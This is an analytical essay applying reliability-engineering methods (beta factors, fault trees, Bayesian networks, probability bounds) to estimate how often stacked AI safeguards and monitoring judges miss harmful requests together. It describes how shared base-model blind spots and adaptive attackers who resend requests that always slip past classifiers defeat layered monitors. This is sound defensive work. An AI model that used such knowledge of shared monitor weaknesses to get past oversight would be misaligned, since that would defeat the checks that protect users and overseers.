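
Hardware engineers use much lower values. According to Rausand, the method in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, produces a beta between 0.005 and 0.05 for logic solvers, the computers that decide whether to act. For sensors, and for devices such as valves that carry out the action, the range is 0.01 to 0.10. The table applies several values of beta to the three automated layers of the running example, again with an independent reviewer.

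| Beta | Where the value comes from | Miss probability of the stack | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independence | 0.00005 | 1 |
| 0.005 | Lowest IEC 61508 value for logic solvers | 0.0001 | 2 times |
| 0.05 | Highest for logic solvers | 0.00054 | 11 times |
| 0.10 | Highest for sensors and valves | 0.00104 | 21 times |
| 0.133 | Fleming's diesel generators | 0.0014 | 27 times |
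| 0.46 | Two Claude judges | 0.0046 | 92 times |
| 1 | Every miss by the best layer shared | 0.01 | 200 times |

An analyst who borrowed the highest hardware value would therefore get a risk between four and five times lower than the judges' beta implies. The hardware range was not meant for this purpose, because the IEC 61508 scoring method covers hardware, and the standard mostly deals with software faults by prescribing good practice instead of a number. The judges' beta is also limited, because it comes from one pair of models reading agent actions, while the running example's layers read chat.

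The same calculation gives a very different result for the written rules that Yang paired with the judges. The rules and Opus shared seven misses, about as many as we would expect by chance, so the best estimate of beta is zero. But that count is uncertain enough that beta could be as high as about 0.14 on Opus's misses, which is above the entire range for hardware.

Fitting a beta doesn't identify the cause of the joint misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* hypothesized that the safeguards failed together because they all protected the same network, but difficulty accounted for most of the correlation. The paper suggests testing the network's role by changing the network and leaving the safeguards alone. If the network is the cause, giving it deeper safety training should make the safeguards' failures less correlated. Without such a test, "common-cause fraction" is a misleading name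 for a fitted beta, because some of the fraction may not come from a common cause.

### Choosing a beta

Rausand lists three ways to choose the number: observed failures, checklists and expert judgement.

Observed failures are the best basis where records exist, and the nuclear industry collects them. The equivalent for AI safeguards would be a list of harmful cases with each safeguard's verdict and model version. Yang's published data include every layer's verdict on 1,119 test actions and the served model version for three of the judges. But these are written examples, and a developer would also want records from real use. Those are harder to collect than records of generator failures, because operators notice when a generator doesn't start, while a harmful request that every safeguard misses looks like an ordinary request in the logs. The record is therefore least likely to include joint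 misses, which are the cases the analyst most needs.

The IEC 61508 method estimates beta without failure records. An assessor answers 37 questions about how a system's designers and operators protect it from shared failures. The questions are grouped under eight kinds of defence: separation of components, differences in design, maturity, analysis, procedures, staff competence, control of the environment and environmental testing. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a beta. Temperature and humidity have little effect on a classifier, but an AI version could include questions about whether two safeguards share a base model, a teacher model or a gateway. Somebody would still have to decide how many points each answer is worth.

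Govardhan Rao points out that a 2024 revision of part of the standard did not change this method, and says the method should take account of AI, among other technologies. She and her colleagues have proposed 33 more questions. They also compared the standard's eight kinds of defence with past safety events on railways. Most of the shared failures came from operations, whereas the standard concentrates on design. If the questions miss the main causes in an industry that has used the method for years, there is little reason to expect them to fit AI products unchanged.

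IEC 61508 also assigns separate betas to failures that a system's self-tests detect and failures they don't. Frequent self-tests can find a shared fault in one channel before it has affected the others. A missed harmful request gives no such warning, so an analyst should use the beta for undetected failures. Seeded test cases might partly replace self-tests if the developer runs them often and stops the product when several layers begin to miss them.

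All three methods rely on expert judgement, and the way the scores are combined can matter more than the scores themselves. In one method from 1987, experts score each of 19 defences between zero and one, with lower scores for stronger defences, and the scores are then multiplied. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) shows that this lets one strong defence hide many weak ones. If 18 defences are nearly useless and score 0.99 each, and one scores 0.1, the product is 0.083, a strong overall score.

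Companies also have a financial reason to choose a low value. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat identify 20 versions of the method and report that companies usually start with IEC 61508, then switch to methods based on their own data once they have some, because a less cautious estimate means fewer safety requirements and lower costs. For an AI developer, the difference between a beta of 0.05 and one of 0.46 might decide whether a product needs another safeguard.

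### Scoring software, and groups that overlap

Shorthill and colleagues wanted betas for nuclear control software, which has far fewer failure records than older equipment. They reweighted a scoring table designed for hardware, which capped beta at 0.3, so that beta could range from 0.001 to 0.999. An assessor grades eight features from A (poor) to E (ideal), adds the points for each grade and divides the total by 100,000 to get beta. The two most heavily weighted features are the similarity of the components and the similarity of their inputs.

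Two identical guards that read the same text would get the worst grade for both. Even with ideal grades for everything else, their beta would be 0.48. Two guards with completely different designs would still have a beta of 0.24, because they read the same input. The 0.48 happens to be close to the judges' 0.46, but this doesn't validate the table for AI, because the weights reflect judgements about nuclear control software and the two judges aren't identical models.

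The table could also be too generous to the running example. An assessor would count the request and the answer as two sources of input and give one of the two best grades, even though the user who writes the request also influences the answer.

The paper's main case is the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, check sensor readings and decide whether to shut down the reactor. All eight run the same software, and the two in each division also read the same sensors. Each processor therefore belongs to two groups, one of eight and one of two. The original beta factor has only one group, so Shorthill and colleagues used a modified version by Kančev and Čepin, in which every group has its own beta.

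| Group | Beta for hardware | Beta for software |
|---|---|---|
| All eight processors | 0.045 | 0.429 |
| The two in one division | 0.123 | 0.568 |
| Left for a processor failing alone | 0.832 | 0.003 |

The software betas add up to 0.997, so under these scores a software fault almost never affects one processor alone. This result rests largely on Shorthill and colleagues' assumption that the software is the same everywhere, not on observed failures. If a group's betas added up to more than 1, the chance of a component failing alone would be negative, and the analyst would have to scale the betas down.

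Overlapping groups are common in AI products. Suppose the assistant and both classifiers in the running example share a base model, with a beta of 0.1, and the two classifiers also learned from the same teacher's labels, with a beta of 0.2. Taking both fractions from 0.05 gives one event of 0.005 that defeats all three layers and another of 0.01 that defeats only the classifiers. The second gets an answer out only if the assistant separately fails to refuse. The probability that all three miss is

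0.005 + 0.01 × 0.095 + 0.035² × 0.095 ≈ 0.0061,

and with the reviewer it is 0.0012. The shared labels, despite having twice the beta, raise the total by only about a sixth. A developer with this stack would gain more by changing the assistant's or the classifiers' base model than by relabelling the training data.

### Three or more layers

In the plain beta model, a failure affects either one component or the entire group. For the three Claude judges in Yang's study, the published counts imply that, if "review" counts as a catch, 49 actions got past exactly one judge, 43 past exactly two and 26 past all three. The plain model has no shared event that defeats two judges and spares the third. An analyst who had tested only Opus and Sonnet would have fitted a shared event to the 49 actions that both missed, and predicted that all three judges would miss about 48 actions instead of 26.

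Govardhan Rao and colleagues likewise report in their review that the plain model works well for two components but underestimates the reliability of systems with more redundancy. Several later methods add parameters to correct this.

The multiple Greek letter method keeps beta but redefines it as the fraction of a component's failures that at least one other component shares. A second letter, gamma, is the fraction of those shared failures that also include a third component, and larger groups need more letters. For three equal components that each fail with probability q, the probability that all three fail from a shared cause is βγq. The three judges made 213 misses between them. At least one other judge shared 164 of these, so beta is 0.77, and all three judges shared 78 of the 164, so gamma is 0.48. With q equal to the average miss rate of 0.127, βγq is 0.046, which matches the 26 of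 560 actions that all three judges missed.

The alpha factor method counts events instead of components. Alpha 1 is the share of failure events that involve exactly one component, alpha 2 the share that involve exactly two, and so on. For the three judges, the values are 0.42, 0.36 and 0.22, based on 118 actions that at least one judge missed. An analyst can calculate these values directly from a log of events, but the raw counts include coincidences. Three independent judges with the same miss rates would have produced about 23 actions missed by exactly two judges and about one missed by all three.

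Both methods normally assume symmetry, meaning that every pair of components is equally likely to fail together, but the judges weren't symmetrical. Of the 43 actions that exactly two judges missed, Haiku and Opus both missed 3, Haiku and Sonnet 17, and Opus and Sonnet 23. A single alpha for all pairs averages over these differences and describes none of the pairs well.

The binomial failure rate method models common causes as shocks that reach every component. Each component then fails independently with probability p. In the earlier example, the same tenth of inputs was hard for every component and each failed on half of those, so a hard input is a shock and p is 0.5. The table compares this method with a beta factor fitted to the same two components, each of which fails on 5% of inputs overall.

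| Components | All fail, beta factor of 0.49 | All fail, binomial failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.0001 |

The two methods give the same result where the analyst has data, but differ by a factor of 250 at ten components. Under the beta factor, layers after the second reduce the risk very little, while under the binomial method each one halves it. Tests on two layers can't distinguish between the methods, so a developer who wants credit for a third or fourth layer has to test three or four together. With Yang's judges, adding a fourth cut the joint misses from 32 to 19, counting "review" as a miss. That is a larger drop than the beta factor predicts, but smaller than the halving the binomial method predicts.

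### When the constant changes

Two layers with different miss rates don't have a single beta. Opus missed 59 actions, Sonnet missed 95, and both missed 49. Fitting one shared event to these figures gives that event a probability of 0.086, which is 82% of Opus's miss rate but only 51% of Sonnet's. Applying Sonnet's beta of 0.51 to Opus's miss rate would put the shared event at 0.054 and underestimate the joint misses. A published beta is therefore of little use without the miss rate it was calculated from.

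New model releases change the miss rates, and beta may change with them. In Yang's collections, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers was steadier than the miss rates. If Haiku and Opus kept their 1.32 equivalent layers while their miss rates fell from 10.5% to 5%, their beta would drop from 0.46 to about 0.36. At a miss rate of 1%, it would be about 0.22. An analyst who kept 0.46 would then overestimate the joint risk, but a hardware value would still give an underestimate. The collections covered a narrow range of miss rates, so beta might instead stay constant while the number of equivalent layers changes.

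Rausand describes a related bookkeeping problem with repairs. Suppose a developer finds a blind spot that two classifiers share and fixes half of it. The shared event falls from 0.005 to 0.0025, and each classifier's miss rate should fall from 0.05 to 0.0475. If the analyst lowers beta to 0.05 but leaves the miss rate at 0.05, the model reclassifies the repaired misses as independent failures. The C-factor method avoids this by expressing shared failures as a fraction of independent ones, so a repair lowers the total. Remeasuring the miss rates after each repair also works.

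Adaptive attackers are a harder problem because they choose which requests to send. In the hard-tenth example, ordinary requests give two classifiers a beta of 0.49, but an attacker who sends only the hard ones lowers the fitted beta to 0 while raising the joint miss rate from 2.5% to 25%. If the attacker then finds one request that always gets past both classifiers and keeps sending it, both miss rates reach 100% and no beta can be fitted. An analyst can use a beta for ordinary harmful requests, but needs a success rate per campaign for adaptive attackers.

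## Writing the shared cause into the tree

A beta factor of 0.1 added a shared failure with probability 0.005 to the running example, but it did not identify the cause. An analyst who can name the cause can draw it in the tree as a separate basic event, which Rausand calls explicit modelling. His example is two sensors that watch for high pressure. Neither detects it if each breaks down separately, if solids plug the pipe connection they share, or if both are wrongly calibrated. An engineer who sees the plugged connection in the tree can estimate how often it happens and decide whether each sensor needs its own connection. Rausand first models the causes he can name, then uses a beta factor or a similar method for the rest.

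### From a list of causes to a probability

The analyst starts by listing candidate causes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) traces failures to data, models, tools and operating environments, people and organisations, adversaries, and governance, and these headings can serve as a checklist. For the running example, they might suggest the three causes below. The analyst then marks which layers each cause can affect.

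| Candidate cause | Input classifier | Assistant's refusal | Output classifier | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request falls into a blind spot of the base model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the reviewer uses an AI tool built on the same model |
| The teacher model labelled this kind of request as harmless | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The gateway is down, and the product lets unchecked messages through | Yes | No | Yes | No |

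*Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, has a similar table for a cooling system with two generators and three pumps. Pumps 1 and 2 share a maintenance team and a room, while pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure. In the paper's illustrative data, the first pair shares about 3.9% of its failures and the second about 0.1%. A single beta for all three pumps would hide this difference.

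Their method groups only components of the same type, so it never links a generator to a pump, even though both generators and two of the pumps are in the same room. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also says these groups usually consist of similar components. Grouping only similar components would be a mistake for an AI product, because one faulty model can mislead both a classifier and a human reviewer, even though they are different kinds of safeguard.

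In the third step, the analyst adds each shared cause to the tree as a single basic event that appears under every gate it affects. A layer now misses a request if it fails on its own or if a shared cause makes it fail, so an OR gate replaces each layer's single box. The blind spot appears under three of these OR gates. The analyst also subtracts the shared part from each layer's own miss rate, so the input classifier's 0.05 splits into 0.005 for the blind spot and 0.045 for everything else.

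The fourth step simplifies the logic so that the repeated event counts once. Let S stand for the blind spot, and a, b, c and d for the separate misses of the input classifier, the assistant, the output classifier and the reviewer. The tree then reads

(S or a) and (S or b) and (S or c) and d,

which is the same as

(S and d) or (a and b and c and d).

The blind spot and a careless reviewer are enough to let the code out. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) points out that a basic event and its repetition are physically the same event. If an analyst enters the blind spot under three different names, the software treats them as three independent events, and the result goes back to 0.00005.

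Finally, the analyst works out the probability separately for each state of the shared cause:

P(all miss) = P(S) × P(all miss | S) + P(no S) × P(all miss | no S).

The probabilities within each term can be multiplied together because events that depend on each other only through a third event become independent once the state of that third event is known. Tolo and Andrews (2025) explain this in *Modelling complexity in system safety*.

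A shared cause can make a layer more likely to fail without making failure certain. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) gives a satellite antenna example in which a common cause with probability 0.108 raises one part's failure probability from 0.019 to 0.187 and another's from 0.013 to 0.143. Conditioning on the cause gives a probability of 0.0031 that both parts fail. Multiplying their overall failure rates gives 0.0010, about a third of that.

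Adding shared causes to the tree for O'Connor and Mosleh's cooling system increases the number of minimal cut sets from four to ten and the probability of system failure from about 0.000048 to 0.000167. A shared failure of both generators accounts for 72% of the new probability, although only 2% of a generator's failures are shared.

### The exposure map

The table of causes and layers resembles the exposure map that He and Yu use to find the smallest number of root faults that can reach enough AI reviewers to approve an action. Each reviewer also has a fault that reaches no other reviewer, so this number is at most the number of approvals required. It is at least the number of approvals required divided by the number of reviewers that the most widespread fault reaches.

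The number can be one however many reviewers there are, because a single fault may reach all of them.

The running example works like a group whose four members must all approve, since a harmful answer gets out only if all four layers miss it. The blind spot affects three of the layers, so a harmful answer gets out only if the reviewer also makes a mistake. If the reviewer asks an assistant built on the same base model, the blind spot alone is enough.

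Whether the tree shows a shared cause also depends on how far upstream the analyst looks. If two reviewers query different services that read the same database, one fault in the database is enough to make both reviewers fail. An analyst who looks only as far as the services may conclude that two separate faults are needed.

He and Yu prove that at least this many faults must occur before the group approves something unsafe, but only under three assumptions:

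- anyone who approves an unsafe action has made a wrong judgement;
- every wrong approval traces back to at least one fault in the model;
- the map includes every reviewer that a fault really reaches.

The last two assumptions are hard to meet because the analyst has to know about the shared parts before the map can show them. Even if all three hold, the result is a count of faults, not a probability. Two reviewers with no shared parts both fail only if two private faults occur, one in each, but those faults may often occur together on requests that are hard for everyone.

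Their tests are simulations in which each reviewer exposed to a fault makes a mistake with a probability that He and Yu set in advance. In one test, an action needed approval from two of three reviewers, and one source of evidence was corrupted. When all three reviewers relied on that source, the group approved 97.3% of unsafe actions if the reviewers were copies of one model and 96.8% if they were three different models. When three copies of one model each had a separate source, the group approved 6.7%.

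These results show that the program does what He and Yu designed it to do. They can't show that separate evidence matters more than separate models, because that comparison left out faults in the model itself, which would have reached all three copies. He and Yu also wrote 120 tasks for testing real models, but they report no results from them.

### The running example in stages

The 0.005 for the blind spot is an assumption, as it was for the beta factor. The arithmetic is the same as for a beta of 0.1, so the stack's miss probability is again about 0.00104, or 21 times the independent product. The layers' separate misses contribute only 0.00004 of this.

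In the second stage, the reviewer asks an assistant built on the same base model for an opinion. The blind spot now affects the reviewer too, but they may still notice the problem. Suppose the reviewer misses these requests with probability 0.60, the value THERP gives for high dependence. An ordinary fault tree can represent this with one more basic event, "the reviewer accepts the assistant's mistaken view", with probability 0.50. The reviewer then misses the request through an error of their own (0.20) or by accepting the mistaken view, which gives 1 − 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60. The stack's miss probability becomes 0.005 × 0.60 + 0.00004, or about 0.0030, which is 61 times the product.

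The third stage adds the model's capability. The harm is a break-in, so the attacker must also complete the steps after getting the code. Suppose a more capable model makes these steps easier and also understands more of the disguised requests that its guards fail to recognise.

| Capability level | Chance of this level | Blind spot defeats the automated layers | Attacker completes the later steps |
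|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.8 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Higher | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.005 | 0.12 |

The averages multiply to 0.0006. The correct calculation multiplies within each level and then averages:

0.8 × 0.0025 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.015 × 0.40 = 0.0013.

This is more than twice as large, as expected from the inequality for capability when both probabilities rise together. The last row of the next table also includes the reviewer and the layers' separate misses.

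| Stage | Code reaches the user | Break-in succeeds | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent layers | 0.00005 | 0.000006 | 1 |
| Blind spot in the base model | 0.00104 | 0.00012 | 21 times |
| Reviewer uses the same model | 0.0030 | 0.00036 | 61 times |
| Capability affects the blind spot and the later steps | 0.0030 | 0.00078 | 131 times |

The last stage leaves the average failure rate of the safeguards unchanged but more than doubles the probability of harm, so tests of the safeguards alone would miss the increase. With a million harmful requests a year, the expected number of successful break-ins is about 780, compared with 6 if everything were independent.

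If more capable models make better guards, the last correction lowers the risk estimate instead of raising it. The shared failure might be 0.006 at the lower level and 0.001 at the higher one, which still averages 0.005. The joint average is then 0.00032, lower than the 0.0006 from multiplying the averages.

### Named causes and beta factors compared

A beta factor and a named cause can give the same total, so the choice between them depends on what the analyst needs to know. A named cause gives readers something more specific to dispute than a beta of 0.1 does. An engineer might object that the output classifier has a different tokenizer, or that the reviewer never uses an assistant, and the analyst can change that part of the tree. However, a named cause with a guessed probability can look better supported than it is.

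The beta factor needs less data than a named cause, because an analyst can fit it to joint test results without knowing why the layers failed. A named cause needs its own probability and the chance that it defeats each layer it reaches, and developers don't keep records of how often requests fall into a base model's blind spots. An analyst could estimate this by rebuilding a single layer on another base model and rerunning the same cases. Joint misses that disappear probably came from the original base model. O'Connor and Mosleh divide failure records by cause, but warn that this makes estimates harder when data are scarce. In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) examine another attempt to include causes in the nuclear industry's calculations.

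The extra work helps when a developer has to choose what to fix. The table starts from the second stage, in which the reviewer uses the same model.

| Change | Code reaches the user |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.0030 |
| Halve the output classifier's separate misses | 0.0030 |
| Give the output classifier another base model, and it still misses half of the blind spot | 0.0015 |
| Stop the reviewer using the assistant | 0.0010 |
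| Give the output classifier another base model, and it misses only 5% of the blind spot | 0.0002 |

Halving the output classifier's separate misses barely changes the result, though its overall miss rate would fall from 0.05 to 0.0275 and the developer would probably count this as a success. Keeping beta fixed at 10% would mislead the analyst here. The shared event would shrink from 0.005 to 0.00275, which is 10% of the new miss rate, and the result would fall to about 0.0017, even though the blind spot has not changed.

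Changing the output classifier's base model could be the best fix in the table or worse than taking the assistant away from the reviewer, depending on how many of the same requests the new classifier misses. Two judges built on different models often miss the same cases, so a developer should test for this overlap before making the change.

O'Connor and Mosleh point out that beta factors and similar ratios also don't let the analyst use knowledge of why a component failed. Suppose the input classifier lets a harmful request through. If an engineer traces the miss to the base model's blind spot, the other two automated layers missed the request too. If the engineer instead finds that somebody set the threshold wrongly on that classifier alone, the other layers' miss rates are no worse than usual. A single beta gives the same estimate of whether the other layers failed in both cases.

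### Causes that nobody listed

Fault tree software can account only for the shared causes an analyst names. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a tool that lets the user define common causes, such as debris from a burst aircraft engine, and generates fault trees that include them. It treats all other faults as independent.

An analyst may overlook a route around all the safeguards, like the forgotten test version of the assistant, or a link between safeguards already in the tree. An overlooked route belongs under an OR gate at the top of the tree. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) describes how an event in the middle of a tree might occur even though none of the events below it did, because the modeller missed a cause. Modellers often allow for this with a "leak", a small probability that the event happens for some reason outside the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge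 that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity, and they don't claim that their cyber models include every path to a successful attack.

The company's written policy is an easily forgotten link between the layers. A gap in it can affect the assistant, the classifiers and the reviewer, since the reviewer approves whatever the rules allow. Such a gap defeats all four layers even if they share no model. If it covered one harmful request in a thousand, it would add 0.001 to the stack's miss probability, a third of the total at the second stage.

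Joint tests can show how much dependence the listed causes don't explain. Suppose tests find that all three automated layers miss 1% of harmful requests. The blind spot and coincidence account for about 0.52%, so the remaining 0.48% becomes one more basic event, "other shared causes". If the reviewer misses 20% of these requests, the stack's miss probability rises from 0.0030 to about 0.0040. If the reviewer's assistant shares the unknown weakness and the reviewer misses 60%, the probability rises to about 0.0059. The analyst has to choose between these two estimates without knowing what the cause is.

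Without joint tests, the analyst can apply a beta factor to the remaining part of the miss rates. A beta of 0.1 on the remaining 0.045 gives 0.0045, close to the figure from the imagined tests. Govardhan Rao considers such methods useful for these residual causes, which come from design, working practices or the environment and don't show up in any single component. He and Yu are stricter and treat every unknown dependence as shared. That is a sensible default for the layers that matter most, but if the analyst knows little about any of the layers, the stack gets hardly any credit for having several.

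The analyst can also leave out named causes that hardly matter. To see whether a dependence is worth modelling, Tolo and Andrews suggest comparing the result with the one that assumes independence. The gateway outage adds 0.00002 to the running example, less than 1% of the second-stage total, so it can be left out. The teacher model's mistaken labels, with a probability of 0.01, would make both classifiers fail, but the assistant and the reviewer would still have to fail too. The labels add about 0.0002, which is small enough to drop from a rough estimate but not from a comparison between two fixes of similar value.

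### When the tree becomes a Bayesian network

The gates in a fault tree are fixed rules. If all the events below an AND gate occur, the event above it always occurs. According to *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007), a Bayesian network generalises a fault tree by replacing these rules with conditional probabilities. Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, give step-by-step instructions for converting a fault tree into a Bayesian network, in which an event that appears several times in the tree becomes a single node. Their example is an industrial controller that shuts down if both of its power supplies fail. If the controller can borrow a spare supply 30% of the time, losing both supplies causes a failure only 70% of the time, and the network can include that probability directly.

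A tree with one or two uncertain causes doesn't need this. The reviewer's 0.60 fitted into the running example with one extra event, and the analyst can handle capability by calculating the tree once for each level and averaging the results. But the number of calculations doubles with each yes/no cause, so six causes need 64. If test results already give the joint miss rate of a group of layers, Tolo and Andrews' method puts that rate into the tree in place of the separate ones, so the analyst doesn't have to model the cause.

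A network is worth the extra work when causes have causes of their own, or when the analyst wants to learn from incidents. Murray and colleagues keep pieces of fault and event trees inside a larger network for this reason. After a failure, an analyst can use a network to calculate how likely each component is to have been at fault. In Portinale and Bobbio's controller, three processing channels feed one voting device. The voter is the only component that can cause a system failure on its own, but it has failed in 12% of system failures, while each of the three processors has failed in 38%. An engineer who looked only for single points of failure would work on the voter first and leave most of the risk in place.

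Jackson and colleagues count this ability to update on new evidence, including incidents and red-team exercises, among the main advantages of Bayesian networks for AI risk. They also warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for them.

In the final stage of the running example, the analyst gives the higher capability level a probability of 0.2 before any incident. One confirmed break-in raises that to about 0.92, because such break-ins are much more likely at the higher level. The estimated probability that the next harmful request leads to a break-in rises from 0.00078 to about 0.0033, whereas a fault tree with fixed probabilities would still give 0.00078.

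## Bounding the risk when the dependence is unknown

An analyst needs joint test results or a borrowed value to set a beta factor, and a separate probability for each named cause. *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures* (Zitrou, 2006) describes parameters like these as hard to estimate even for nuclear plants, which pool their failure records internationally. An analyst who has only the four miss probabilities can still calculate the highest and lowest possible miss probability for the stack.

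### The range that separate miss rates allow

A request that gets past every layer also gets past the one with the smallest miss probability, so the probability that all the layers miss can't exceed that layer's miss probability.

The lower limit comes from the catches. The chance that at least one layer catches a request is at most the sum of the separate catch probabilities, because the sum counts a request twice if two layers catch it. For n layers with miss probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that sum is n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). Subtracting it from 1 gives

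max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all miss) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. In the running example, the four probabilities add up to 0.40, and subtracting 3 gives a negative number, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is 0.05, the smallest of the four. Of a million harmful requests, anywhere from none to 50,000 could get through. Multiplying the probabilities gives 50, which is close to the bottom of that range. The lower bound rises above zero only when the layers are weak. For example, if two layers each miss 70% of requests, at least 40% of requests must get past both.

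Both ends of the range, 0 and 0.05, are possible. If every request carries a random number between 0 and 1, and each layer misses the requests numbered below its miss probability, then all four layers miss every request numbered below 0.05. If instead the input classifier misses the numbers from 0 to 0.05, the assistant those from 0.05 to 0.15, the output classifier those from 0.15 to 0.20 and the reviewer those from 0.20 to 0.40, no request gets past more than one layer. Separate tests would find the same four miss rates in both cases. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), on the reliability of AI agents built from several parts, proves that the separate rates alone cannot give tighter bounds. Testing each layer on more cases makes the 0.05 more precise but doesn't narrow the range below it.

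Analysts often have reason to believe that the dependence is not negative, meaning that each layer is at least as likely to miss a harmful request that the earlier layers missed as it is to miss harmful requests in general. If so, every conditional miss probability is at least as large as that layer's overall miss rate, and the stack's miss probability is at least 0.00005, the figure for independent layers.

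Even if each pair of layers is positively correlated, all the layers together can fail less often than independence predicts. Three safeguards might each miss half of all requests, with each pair missing 25.3% together, slightly more than the 25% expected by chance. All three could still miss only 4% together, compared with 12.5% under independence. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives a similar example for steps in an agent's work. Layers also fail together less often than independence predicts if a developer has deliberately trained one to catch what another misses.

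### When a stack does worse than its best layer

The common upper bound, that a stack is no worse than its best layer, always holds if that layer's miss rate is measured on requests as they reach it inside the stack. However, developers usually test a layer alone. Suppose a guard misses 5% of harmful requests when tested alone, but 8% once a company adds a step in front of it that paraphrases requests to remove odd formatting. The stack may then miss 8% too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, none of the four two-layer stacks did better than its stronger layer alone.

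The bound also depends on the mix of requests. In the earlier example, a tenth of requests were hard for every layer, and each classifier missed half of those. The upper bound for an attacker who sends only hard requests is therefore 0.5.

### What joint tests add

Any request that gets past the whole stack also gets past every pair of layers in it, so the measured joint miss rate for one pair is an upper bound for the whole stack, whatever the other layers do. In the running example, a phi of 0.3 between the two classifiers lowers the upper bound from 0.05 to 0.01675, the fraction of requests that both classifiers miss.

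The five layers in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* show how much joint tests can help. The table uses the 560 actions that the layers should have blocked and counts "review" as a miss.

| What the analyst knows | Actions that all five layers miss |
|---|---|
| Each layer's own misses | At most 55 |
| The misses that each pair shares | At most 7 |
| The result of testing all five together | 2 |
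| Each layer's own misses, assuming independence | 0.02 expected |

Pairing the written rules with Claude Opus lowered the limit from 55 to 7. The best pair of judges would have lowered it only to 27.

Even a perfect joint test leaves a limit above zero. If the true joint miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

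q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 560 cases this limit is 0.0053, or about 0.5%, and dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, uses the formula in a proposed but not yet validated method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Showing that the running example's joint miss rate is no higher than 0.00005 would take about 60,000 harmful requests without a joint miss. On the 129 cases where Yang's rules shared no misses with any judge, the limit is 2.3%.

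The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same mix as real requests. Testers often reword a few attacks many times. If the 560 requests were 56 ideas in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of an idea got the same result, the test would contain only 56 independent cases. The limit would then be 5.2%, no better than the limit from a single classifier. The result also applies only to the versions tested. Srivastava would give each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that replacing a model invalidates the results that relied on it.

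### Carrying ranges through a whole tree

Probability bounds analysis applies the same reasoning to every gate. The analyst enters a range wherever a probability or a dependence is uncertain and calculates the resulting range for the top event. Under the Fréchet bounds for an OR gate, its probability is at least the largest of its input probabilities and at most their sum. If a forgotten test version of the assistant is open with probability 0.001, combining it with the running example's stack (0 to 0.05) gives a range from 0.001 to 0.051.

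The miss rates can also be ranges. If testers estimated each classifier's miss rate of 0.05 from 20 misses in 400 requests, the 95% interval would be about 0.03 to 0.076, and the upper end of the tree's range would rise to about 0.077. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) uses ranges for the components in a pressure tank's fault tree and recalculates the tree under independence, partly known dependence and unknown dependence. According to the paper, earlier work on the same tree found that assuming independence underestimated the probability of failure.

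Identifying a shared cause doesn't by itself narrow the range. In the running example, the base model's blind spot contributes 0.005 to each automated layer's miss probability. The classifiers' other misses, with probability 0.045 each, could still coincide with one another and with the misses of the assistant and the reviewer, so the upper bound is again 0.05. The figure of 0.00104 for an identified blind spot depended on treating all the remaining misses as independent.

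When a claim needs every layer to work, the bounds give a minimum probability that it is true, however the layers depend on each other. If a safety case makes ten claims, each held with 95% confidence, the probability that all ten are true is between 50% and 95%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates such a minimum for three layers of checks on an AI agent. The minimum is 0.770 in the paper's illustrative example, and the paper derives further bounds from data on how often two or three layers fail together.

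### The square-root method

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, needed single figures rather than ranges. Its analysts took the geometric mean of a lower and an upper bound, which is the square root of their product. The lower bound was the result for independent failures, and the upper bound was the smallest single probability. The running example gives

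sqrt(0.00005 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0016,

or 32 times the independent figure.

Reliability engineers have since criticised the method because no theory explains why the joint failure rate of two components should fall halfway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. The method also gives the same answer for two copies of one guard as for two guards with nothing in common. For two components that each fail with probability p, it implies that the second fails in √p of the cases where the first does. That is 22% when p is 0.05 but 1% when p is 0.0001, so the method treats components as more independent when each is more reliable on its own.

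The square-root method errs in both directions on Yang's data. Counting "review" as a catch, it predicts that Haiku and Opus would miss about 19 of the same actions, but they missed 29. For the rules and Opus, it predicts about 22 shared misses, but there were 7.

Extra layers make the problem worse. If the company in the running example installed a second copy of its input classifier, the method would lower the estimate from 0.0016 to about 0.00035, even if the copy missed exactly the same requests as the original. The square root may be a rough first guess for two very different components, but it should not support a claim that a particular stack is safe.

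### Multiplying by the chance of imperfection

Software reliability researchers have looked for conditions under which multiplying is legitimate. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International considered a system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. One is complex and certainly has faults. The other is so simple that it might be perfect, meaning that it would never fail on any input. They showed that

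P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

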